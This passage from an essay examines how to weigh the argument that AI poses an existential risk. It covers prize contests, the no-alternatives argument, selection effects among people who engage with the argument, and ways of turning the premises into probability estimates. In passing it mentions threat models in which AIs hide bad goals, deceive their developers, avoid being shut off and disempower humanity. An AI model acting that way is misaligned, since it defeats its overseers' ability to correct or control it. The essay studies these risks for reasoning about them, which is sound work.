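Critics also need a clear statement of the argument. One of Armstrong's readers complained that he had not stated the AI risk argument, but only linked to "a long and rambling document" by Yudkowsky. Another said that understanding part of the case required reading half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of blog posts. An argument presented this way can go unrefuted for years because nobody is sure what would refute it. Carlsmith's six numbered premises, published in 2021, are much easier for critics to address, so each year that they go unrefuted should count for more.

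Some patches improve an argument, so Armstrong was too harsh in considering it strong evidence of a flaw if defenders keep patching an argument to protect it from criticism. Carlsmith's version avoids Christiano's objection by not assuming a sudden leap in AI abilities, which leaves fewer ways for it to be wrong. But a defender who answers an objection by adding an assumption, such as that AIs will hide every sign of bad goals, makes the argument less likely to be true, even if it becomes easier to defend.

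### Two attempts to buy a refutation

Armstrong assumed that critics with a good objection would publish it where others could find it. A reader warned that someone who controls a debate could let in only bad criticisms. Nobody controls the debate about AI to that extent. A more likely problem is that able people who find the whole subject silly never write about it, which also affects who is left to argue.

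In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes partly to test the theory that experts could readily explain the errors in speculation about existential risk from AI but couldn't be bothered to engage with it. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that could replace human workers in any job at low cost. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

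The fund also planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of short-term prediction, look for strong entries that its own judges had wrongly rejected. This was close to the neutral jury Armstrong's commenter had wanted. But FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, so the test never gave a result. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

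Some commenters had already doubted that the contest would reveal a flaw if there was one. Three months was a short time to work out a new objection, and entrants didn't know which of the fund's beliefs to attack. One commenter pointed to hostile reviews of earlier reports that the fund's staff relied on. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, had put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". The growth report's author replied that he still disagreed and had explained why. Those reports were about growth and when AGI would arrive, not extinction, but the exchange shows that two informed people can read the same review and disagree about whether it succeeded.

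The offer did attract serious criticism. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Grace's essay on the basic case for AI risk among the posts tagged for the contest.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners included an essay by Quintin Pope arguing that evolution gives no evidence for one popular disaster scenario, and one by David Wheaton that put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft replied in the forum discussion that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as moving the judges' views "a ton".

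This is the closest we have to a completed test, and it favours Armstrong a little. Critics had prize money to compete for and a clear question to answer, and the best of them did not change the judges' minds very much. However, the judges worked for an organisation that was already funding work on the risk, and Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners. If the argument were flawed, a 20% or 30% chance that critics would have exposed the flaw still seems more reasonable than 70%, so the lack of a refutation raises the odds that the argument is sound by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

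### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory they can't yet test because nobody has thought of another one that works. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this can be legitimate. Under some conditions, a failure to find alternatives makes it more probable that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning it fits all past and future observations.

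The failure can't support the theory directly, since a theory of particles makes no predictions about what physicists will think of. The link between them is the number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be adequate. The proof has five conditions:

- Once someone knows how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists haven't found one gives no further information about the theory.
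- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Extra alternatives never make it more probable that scientists will find none, and extra difficulty never makes it less probable.
- Extra alternatives never make it more probable that the theory is adequate.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller number makes it strictly more probable both that scientists find none and that the theory is adequate.

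Write T for "the theory is adequate" and F for "scientists have found no alternative". The proof shows that

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, and dⱼ is the probability that the problem has difficulty j. If there are i alternatives, tᵢ is the probability that the theory is adequate, and fᵢⱼ is the probability of finding no alternatives when the difficulty is j. The sum runs over every difficulty and every pair of numbers i and k. The two brackets never have opposite signs, because having fewer alternatives pushes both in the same direction. The total is therefore positive, so F makes T more probable. Dawid and colleagues show that this still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

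An example with made-up numbers shows how little a failure to find alternatives can support a theory. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and is adequate 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. The prior probability that it is adequate is then 50%. If scientists would miss all five alternatives 40% of the time, finding none raises that probability to about 63%. If the problem is so hard that they would miss all five 90% of the time, it rises to only about 52%.

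Dawid and colleagues admit this weakness. Finding no alternative also makes it more probable that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) adds the possibility that scientists haven't been diligent or clever enough. The suggested remedy is to check whether earlier theories without known rivals went on to make successful predictions. If they did, physicists have reason to expect the same of a new one. Physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed because they saw no alternative to the model that predicted it. Dawid and colleagues, writing for Oxford University Press's blog, count its discovery at CERN as a striking success for this kind of reasoning.

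*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) states the requirement more strictly. A lack of alternatives significantly supports a theory only alongside at least one other argument, such as a track record or the theory's success in explaining something it was not designed to explain. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) notes that cautious scientists usually say only that a theory is the best available.

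The theorem applies to Armstrong's case if "flaws" replaces "alternatives". An argument with no flaws is sound, so its conclusion is true, and critics are less likely to find a flaw if there are few. The theorem requires that how hard flaws are to find be independent of how many there are, which is doubtful because vague premises make flaws both more numerous and harder to pin down. But *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need this condition. The missing track record is a more serious problem, because nobody has a set of earlier arguments about superintelligence that critics failed to refute and events then confirmed. Dawid and colleagues see the same problem in philosophy, where theories have no record of empirical testing, so nobody can measure how much a lack of alternatives supports a theory.

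Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question by assuming that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has, when scientists don't pick theories at random. He also offers a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 10%, five of which imply some background theory. When scientists rule out one of the five, the background theory becomes less probable, and he calculates that the other four should each fall to about 9.9% even though they now have fewer rivals. But his calculation counts the same evidence twice, and the nine remaining probabilities add up to about 101%. Bayes' rule raises each of the nine to 11.1%.

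His general objection is better than his example, but it has less force against Armstrong. The number of flaws matters to whether a conclusion is true because an argument with no flaws can't have a false conclusion.

In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Menon (2018) accepts that there may be some support but argues that the proof can't guarantee more than a negligible amount. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that significant support requires only assumptions that are plausible in a successful research field. That reply may work for particle physics, but forecasting what superintelligence will do is not yet a successful research field, so Menon's objection still holds for the AI risk argument.

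### The same test for arguments that AI will be safe

Optimists could make Armstrong's argument too. If nobody has refuted a case for expecting AI to be safe, that should count in its favour, by an amount that again depends on how likely critics were to expose a flaw. Suppose someone with a 10% credence in catastrophe knows of two unrefuted arguments, one for it and one against it. If critics were equally likely to expose a flaw in either, the two Bayes factors cancel and the credence stays at 10%. If critics had a 70% chance of exposing a flaw in the argument for safety but only a 20% chance for the argument for catastrophe, the credence falls to about 4%. With those two figures swapped, it rises to about 23%.

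Detailed arguments for safety may well face tougher critics. Essays such as Wheaton's appear on forums full of people who worry about AI and have the knowledge and motive to find mistakes. Vaguer optimism deserves less credit for remaining unrefuted. One of Armstrong's readers observed that people who treat a good outcome as the default often answer the AI risk argument by repeating that things will work out, which gives critics no premises to attack.

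People also disagree about which sceptical arguments have been refuted. One of the essays that won first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest argued from interest rates that investors did not expect AGI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. In the forum discussion, a commenter wrote that he had rebutted the essay when it first appeared, still stood by almost all of his rebuttal, and couldn't understand why the judges rated the essay so highly. Whether readers count the essay as refuted may therefore depend on whether they trust the commenter or the judges.

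The typical mistake is to judge one side's record more strictly than the other's. A defender of the AI risk argument may be impressed that it has gone ten years without a refutation, but say that an optimistic argument has survived only because nobody has bothered to answer it. Critics do the reverse. Both inconsistencies become visible when the speaker has to estimate, for each argument, how probable it is that somebody would have found a flaw by now if it had one, and that the speaker would have admitted it.

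## Check who stayed to argue, and when doubt needs no counter-argument

Sceptics point out that many experts are unconvinced by the AI risk argument. Defenders often answer that those experts haven't engaged with it, and that most people who do engage come to accept it. The second claim may well be true. Armstrong's case for trusting an argument that critics have failed to refute has a similar basis, since he could count only the failures of people who cared enough to write. Neither observation is much evidence until we know how many people began listening and why the others stopped.

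### How people drop out of a long argument

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell on how this can mislead. Someone hears a round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. If the arguments don't seem good enough, the listener leaves. Otherwise the listener stays, raises an objection and hears the reply. How convincing a round seems depends partly on its quality and partly on chance, so people leave at different points.

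Suppose 1,000 people start listening to an argument with five steps, and 80% of those who hear each step accept it and go on to the next:

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Four in five of the people who hear the last step believe the conclusion, but these believers are only a third of those who began. The 672 sceptics disagree about what is wrong with the argument, and even their largest group, the 200 who rejected the opening step, is smaller than the group of believers. A believer can therefore truthfully tell any sceptic that most people who considered the sceptic's objection thought it was mistaken. Trammell calls this position "extremely secure-feeling", and believers would be in it whether or not the conclusion was true.

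If all 1,000 people had to hear all five steps and accepted them at the same rates, 328 would still accept everything, but they would be 33% of the people who know the argument instead of 80%. In this example, dropping out makes belief look more common among informed people without adding any believers, because most of the sceptics leave before they hear the whole argument.

Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments that real people pick up pieces of the arguments at different rates and at some point get fed up with the whole subject, rather than hearing the arguments in a fixed order and quitting at one of them. He didn't think this mattered much, and it doesn't if the people who get fed up are the ones who were finding the arguments weak.

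People who know an argument well tend to be those who chose to keep studying it, so their agreement is not an impartial verdict. Anyone who hears that "everyone who has really studied this agrees" can ask how many people started studying it and what reasons the others gave for stopping.

### Weak early steps

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, adds that a bad early step makes people less likely to catch flaws in the later ones. Suppose only 20% of listeners accept the opening step, and the other four steps are as convincing as before. Then 102 people hear the last step instead of 410. If one listener in 200 would notice a flaw in that step and say so, the chance that anybody does falls from 87% to 40%. The real chance is probably even lower, because someone who accepted a bad opening step is less likely than average to notice a bad fifth one.

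1a3orn compares this with the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for a small payment now. The scammer deliberately tells an implausible story to put off people who would have seen through it later. A rude leader can drive critics away from a movement in the same way. Fewer outsiders bother to read the leader's work, and the followers are then impressed that nobody can refute it. 1a3orn doesn't think anybody has to plan this, because movements that put off their critics early hear fewer objections afterwards and so tend to survive.

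Many people probably stop engaging with the argument for AI risk at the idea of a machine taking over the world, because it sounds like science fiction. They never consider whether engineers could correct a misaligned system in time, so a shortage of objections to that later step is weak evidence that it is right. But an odd-sounding first step isn't necessarily wrong, and a true argument that began with one would lose critics in the same way.

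Gyges recommends 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* and says it makes a good case that having a lot of arguments is no merit in itself. Gyges also thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme, an idea that spreads easily, than because of any particular argument. That may be true of many believers, and it is a reason to give less weight to how many there are. It doesn't show that the premises are false, since true ideas can spread easily too.

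### Which arguments people go looking for

Selection also affects which arguments exist. People who think dowsing works may spend years writing about it, while those who think it is nonsense do something else, so a library's books on dowsing will be mostly favourable. Similarly, a small group of able people has spent about two decades developing arguments that AI is dangerous, some of them for a living. A neuroscientist who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to make a career of saying so. If pressed for an objection, the neuroscientist will probably give a hasty one that defenders can already answer, though it might have been much better after five years of full-time work.

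The supply of arguments is probably somewhat lopsided, but a reader can still find the best ones on each side and compare them. AI companies have reasons to want good arguments that AI is safe, and far more people work on building AI than on warning about it. The debate is also old enough that a missing argument matters less than it would have in 2005. People who are worried about AI look for objections too. Grace published her list of gaps in the case for AI risk on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the subject, and warned readers that other writers might already have filled some of them.

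The LessWrong user Raemon did roughly that, and gave the best reply to Trammell's point in the discussion of Noosphere89's post. Raemon had hesitated to fully accept the AI risk argument because it was complicated, and a clever arguer might make a false claim sound right. Over four years of reading the critics, including Robin Hanson, Raemon came to think that "they didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". On this view, the critics engaged so poorly that their disagreement was only weak evidence against the argument.

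Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for an argument, but thought selection so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence. The example with 1,000 listeners supports this. Of the 672 sceptics, 590 never hear the last step, so they miss any main points in it, whether the conclusion is true or false. Raemon's other observation is more impressive because it concerns critics who did stay to the end. Some recent critics have dealt with most of the real points, and Raemon still found that none of them showed that AI isn't extremely risky. However, this is Raemon's own judgement, and Raemon may be a product of the same selection.

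Selection also affects groups of people who doubt the risk. If everyone in a university department who becomes worried about AI leaves to work on safety, those who remain can say that nobody around them who understands the technology is worried. Some worried people may stay but keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to laugh.

### Evidence that a filter is at work

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which appears to conflict with that figure. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field concludes that AI safety communication should begin by explaining the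 basic concepts.

That may be good advice, but the pattern doesn't show that explaining the argument makes people worried. It would also appear if people who were already worried read more about the subject. In the example with 1,000 listeners, every believer has heard the last step and most sceptics haven't, although the step convinces only people who already accepted the other four. Since both explanations predict the pattern, the Bayes factor between them is close to 1.

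Field's sample was also a selected one. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them had taken part in a single AI safety fellowship, which people presumably join because they are worried. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but many of them may never have come across instrumental convergence, and probably hadn't studied and rejected it. So neither group's views are much evidence of how a well-informed person with no prior leaning would judge the argument.

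Choosing the listeners at random removes part of the problem. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were chosen at random from papers submitted to two major machine-learning conferences. Gates asked whether they accepted two arguments: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Opinion was fairly evenly divided on each. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. So the arguments do affect people who hadn't sought them out, though the researchers accepted them less readily than you would guess from talking to people in AI safety.

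Even these interviews had a small selection effect. Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their mind. If none of the other 39 had, the figure for all 97 would be 25%.

To test this properly, researchers would pay randomly chosen people to hear every step of the argument and replies to their own objections, and record what they believed after each step. They could then compare this group with volunteers who had worked through the same material by choice. If 80% of the volunteers who finished believed the conclusion but only a third of the paid group did, most of the agreement among volunteers would be due to who had stayed. If the paid group also ended up near 80%, the agreement would be due to the argument itself. Studies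 in which forecasters with opposite views debated each other at length come closer to this test than any survey does.

An easier check is to see how many believers drop out when the argument gains a new, difficult step. On Trammell's account, believers in a weak argument reached the end partly by luck, so some of them should reject the new step too (a fifth of them, in the example). If almost nobody ever does, either the argument is unusually good or something other than luck, such as loyalty or temperament, is keeping people in.

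### When every argument sounds right

A filter weakens the evidence from other people's agreement. But a reader who has gone through the argument alone, can't find a false premise and still doesn't believe the conclusion may feel obliged to accept it.

Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that this is often a mistake. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a series of cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since some of those convincing arguments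 had to be wrong, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

His justification is Bayesian. If good and bad arguments convince a reader equally often, finding an argument convincing has a Bayes factor of 1, so the reader should keep their original credence. But Alexander also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right, which Bayes' rule doesn't support. A factor of 1 leaves a credence of 10% at 10%, and plenty of people would consider a 10% chance of extinction serious. Learned helplessness is a reason to keep that credence, so it can't justify lowering it to zero.

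Readers can test themselves much as Alexander did, by reading the best case for catastrophe and the best case for safety in the same week. If each seems unanswerable until they read the other, their feeling of being convinced is very weak evidence. It is some evidence if one case still looks better after its critics have replied. For someone whom true arguments convince 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, being convinced has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which raises a 10% probability to about 14%.

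Alexander doesn't recommend this attitude for every subject. He says he generally trusts his own reasoning, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He evidently doesn't put arguments about AI in that category, given how seriously he takes the risk of extinction.

A law student commenting on the essay gave an example of someone who seems to have been right without offering a counter-argument. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. The student had researched the history of eugenics and found that its supporters had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. The student admits that Butler may just have been lucky. People also remember lone dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who turned out to be wrong.

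### Arguing backwards from the conclusion

Another way to resist an argument is to reason backwards from its conclusion. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, even if nobody can say which. The philosopher G. E. Moore used this reasoning against arguments that nobody can know whether a world outside the mind exists. He was surer that he had a hand than of any premise in those arguments, so he rejected the premises.

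Someone who is confident that humanity will survive can do the same to the two-premise version of the AI risk argument:

1. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
2. AI systems will not destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will not become extremely powerful.

This is as valid as the original. The sceptic can instead accept that AI will become extremely powerful and give up the "if" premise. But they can't keep all their credences unchanged. The probability that two premises are both true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 100%, so a person who gives each premise 70% must give the conclusion at least 40%. If they insist on 5% for the conclusion, their credences in the premises can total at most 105%, so at least one must fall well below 70%.

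The strength of this reply then depends on how good the evidence is that the conclusion is false. Moore could see his hand, but nobody can see that humanity will survive the century, and a feeling that the idea is absurd is a weak substitute. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on this style of reply, includes the example of Albert Einstein, who objected to quantum mechanics in the 1930s because he had worked out that it implied what he called "spooky action at a distance". Decades later, experiments supported quantum mechanics.

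The essay also quotes a useful distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. Countering an argument means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, while refuting it, or "invalidating" it in Drescher's term, means showing what is wrong with it. He thinks a firm rebuttal has to do both, because otherwise each side keeps repeating its own argument as though that answered the other's. By this standard, someone who responds by arguing from humanity's survival has at best countered the AI risk argument, and hasn't explained where it fails.

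Someone certain of catastrophe can also reject any case for safety, however good, by concluding that it must have a false premise somewhere. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that this move can become "a license for fanaticism". It cites Thomas Nagel's account of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who holds that biological evidence against the resurrection need not shake a Christian who believes in it by faith. A reader can catch this abuse by asking what evidence the speaker has against the conclusion apart from disliking it, and whether they would let an opponent with the same amount of evidence reason the same way.

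### What an amateur may dismiss

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives a careful defence of dismissing arguments one can't fault. Nearly everyone does this sometimes. A person who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that there is one. Fantl argues that even on disputed questions in politics, religion and science, someone can spend a long time on an argument, find every step compelling, and still know that its conclusion is false.

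Whether someone keeps their knowledge when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it depends on how surprising it would be for a misleading argument to seem flawless to them. Someone who has never studied statistics could easily miss an error in a statistical argument, so they learn little from failing to find one. Fantl concludes that being an amateur can protect a person's knowledge if that knowledge rests on evidence they are competent to judge. He applies this to atheists faced with the argument that physical constants look fine-tuned for life, and to people who don't believe in psychic powers but can't fault the statistics offered as evidence of those powers.

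Fantl's defence protects people who already *know* that the conclusion is false, so it suits a reader who can't evaluate claims about gradient descent less well than it seems to. An atheist's sense that there is obviously no God might, as Fantl suggests, sum up a lifetime of experience, but no one has comparable experience of superintelligence. A reader who thinks humanity will probably survive may hold that opinion with good reason, but it is hard to see how they could know it in the way they know that 1 is not 0.

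The protection also weakens as a reader learns more. Fantl points out that an author who explains the opposing case well teaches readers to judge the author's own argument, and a reader who has learned to do this and still can't find a flaw has less excuse for dismissing it. By that reasoning, someone who has skimmed a summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can more reasonably dismiss its argument than someone who has learned how developers train AI and followed the debate about evolution.

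### The price of ignoring a true warning

The drawback of all these ways of refusing an argument is that they work equally well against true arguments, as Alexander concedes. He thinks most people are right to ignore clever arguments for strange conclusions most of the time, but that only people who take such arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

Suppose a person hears twenty alarming arguments, can't fault any of them, and dismisses them all. If nineteen have false conclusions, the policy is right 95% of the time, but the one mistake may be disastrous. A similar policy is less dangerous in medicine. Alexander praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until a long series of trials and reviews has confirmed the result, and if the treatment works, patients get it some years late. If the AI risk argument is right, confirmation might come too late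 to act on.

A person can doubt the argument without refuting it and still listen to objections. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger replies to the best comments on their recent announcement that they no longer believed in AI doom. Hundreds of people had responded. Asked why an AI that thought at enormous speed would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath, the blogger admitted to having no "ironclad proof" and said that fellow sceptics' arguments on the point weren't reassuring either. The blogger still doubted one particular premise, that language models will turn into agents with goals of their own, but described the reasons for that doubt as little more than a strong hunch. A critic can respond to this because the blogger has identified the disputed premise and how confident they are in doubting it.

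## Turn the premises into a probability

Someone who doubts a premise of the AI risk argument but can't refute it still gives it some probability. Combining the probabilities of all the premises gives a probability for the conclusion. But two people who start with the same figures can get answers as far apart as 6% and 94% if they set up the calculation differently.

### Multiply conditional probabilities

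The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other in cases where the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a traveller needs two flights to leave on time, and each does so on 80% of days. The weather tends to delay both flights or neither, so if the first leaves on time, the second is more likely to as well, perhaps in 95% of cases. The chance that both leave on time is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives only 64% because it ignores the effect of the weather on both flights.

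In a longer chain, each probability is likewise conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. People often forget this by the fourth or fifth step. A good check is to ask them to describe the world at that point, including what must have surprised them by then.

### Four layers of protection

Cappelen and colleagues apply this rule to their four survival stories. They treat the stories as layers of protection, each with holes in it, so that AI destroys humanity only if it gets through all four. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. The risk is the product of four probabilities:

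- that there is no technical plateau
- that there is no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau
- that alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind
- that oversight fails, given that everything else has failed

If each layer has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, and at 20% each it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for several imaginary people:

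| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that modest disagreements about single stories become an enormous disagreement about the total risk. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so across four layers their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561.

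They also conclude that the risk is significant, because every story faces serious difficulties and nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% can put the risk below 5% only if they are at least 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work.

That conclusion depends in part on the long period they consider. They doubt oversight partly because small risks add up over thousands of years. If a monitoring system had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year and was never improved, it would have about an 86% chance of failing within 2,000 years. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts for this century.

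The moderate optimist's row also shows how easily people forget to condition. The alignment figure should describe a world where countries have already failed to agree on a ban, perhaps because they were racing one another. Developers in a race have less time for safety, so the chance of success may be lower than the 50% that might hold across all imaginable attempts. If the chance of alignment falls to 30% and that of oversight to 20%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 14%. Adding a fifth layer with a 20% chance of holding, to allow for survival stories that nobody has thought of, would lower the risk to about 11%.

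### Carlsmith's estimate and what became of it

Carlsmith made a similar calculation in 2021, but he multiplied premises that lead to catastrophe instead of failures of protection:

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
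| Some seek power and do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two credences of 40% lower the result most. Carlsmith was unsure how often an unsafe system would look attractive, because an AI that pretends to be safe must have particular incentives and fool developers who are looking for deception. He also saw a huge gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone. People might well respond to the damage in time.

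He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and warned readers not to take the result too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about catastrophes outside the list. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) that the technology AI companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. The 5% figure is therefore out of date as a statement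 of his view, though the new one doesn't directly replace it, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. In 2016 he described what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, using an article by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

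Yudkowsky blames three habits. People multiply unconditional probabilities, or they try to condition on the earlier steps but underestimate how much they would change their minds if those surprises really happened. They forget that the outcome may be reachable without some of the listed steps. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%.

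The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the list or the figures. Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion of his reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. A critic therefore has to show which figure is wrong, not just point out that an estimate has many stages.

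The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied at length and set out the five chances of survival behind that figure:

- 10% that nobody ever builds a dangerous enough AI
- 70% that ordinary training with human feedback makes it safe
- 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training doesn't
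- 60% that people notice a near miss and shut the dangerous AIs down
- 20% that even a superintelligence couldn't kill or disempower everyone

The risk is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each figure assumed the earlier protections had failed. Harms thinks saying so is not enough, and the figures give this some support. If ordinary training fails, the most likely reason is that alignment is harder than people expected, which would make the better methods less likely to work too. An AI that is still misaligned after both is also probably good at hiding its goals. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of catching the AI from 60% to 30%, raises the risk to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 9%.

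Two plausible corrections thus more than triple the risk, but leave it far below the 90% that MIRI's research leaders believe in. Harms adds that the list omits other routes to disaster, such as people slowly losing out to AIs in the economy. Bentham's Bulldog does estimate the risk from misuse separately, at 8%. His overall estimate of the risk from AI is therefore higher than 2.6%, and about 10% if the two dangers are independent.

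### One event described both ways

Soares starts from the opposite assumption, that catastrophe has many routes and will happen by default, while survival requires many things to go right. For example, at least one leading organisation must have enough time to make its AI safe, researchers must notice every lethal problem in advance, and managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. He puts the risk above 90% within our lifetimes. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that Carlsmith's premises concern avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this biases readers towards low estimates.

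A museum fire shows how much the choice of list matters. Suppose the museum has four safeguards: sprinklers, an alarm, a hydrant, and a fire brigade that must arrive in time. Each has an independent 50% chance of working.

- If the museum burns down only when all four safeguards fail, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.
- If the museum survives only when all four work, its chance of survival is about 6%, and the risk is about 94%.

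There are 16 equally probable combinations of working and failing safeguards. All the safeguards fail in one combination, all work in another, and the remaining 14 are mixed. The two calculations differ because one counts the mixed combinations as survival and the other counts them as destruction. For a better estimate, we have to know how the safeguards work. If the sprinklers can put out the fire by themselves, but the brigade needs both an alarm and a hydrant, the museum survives in 9 of the 16 combinations, so the risk is 7 in 16, or about 44%.

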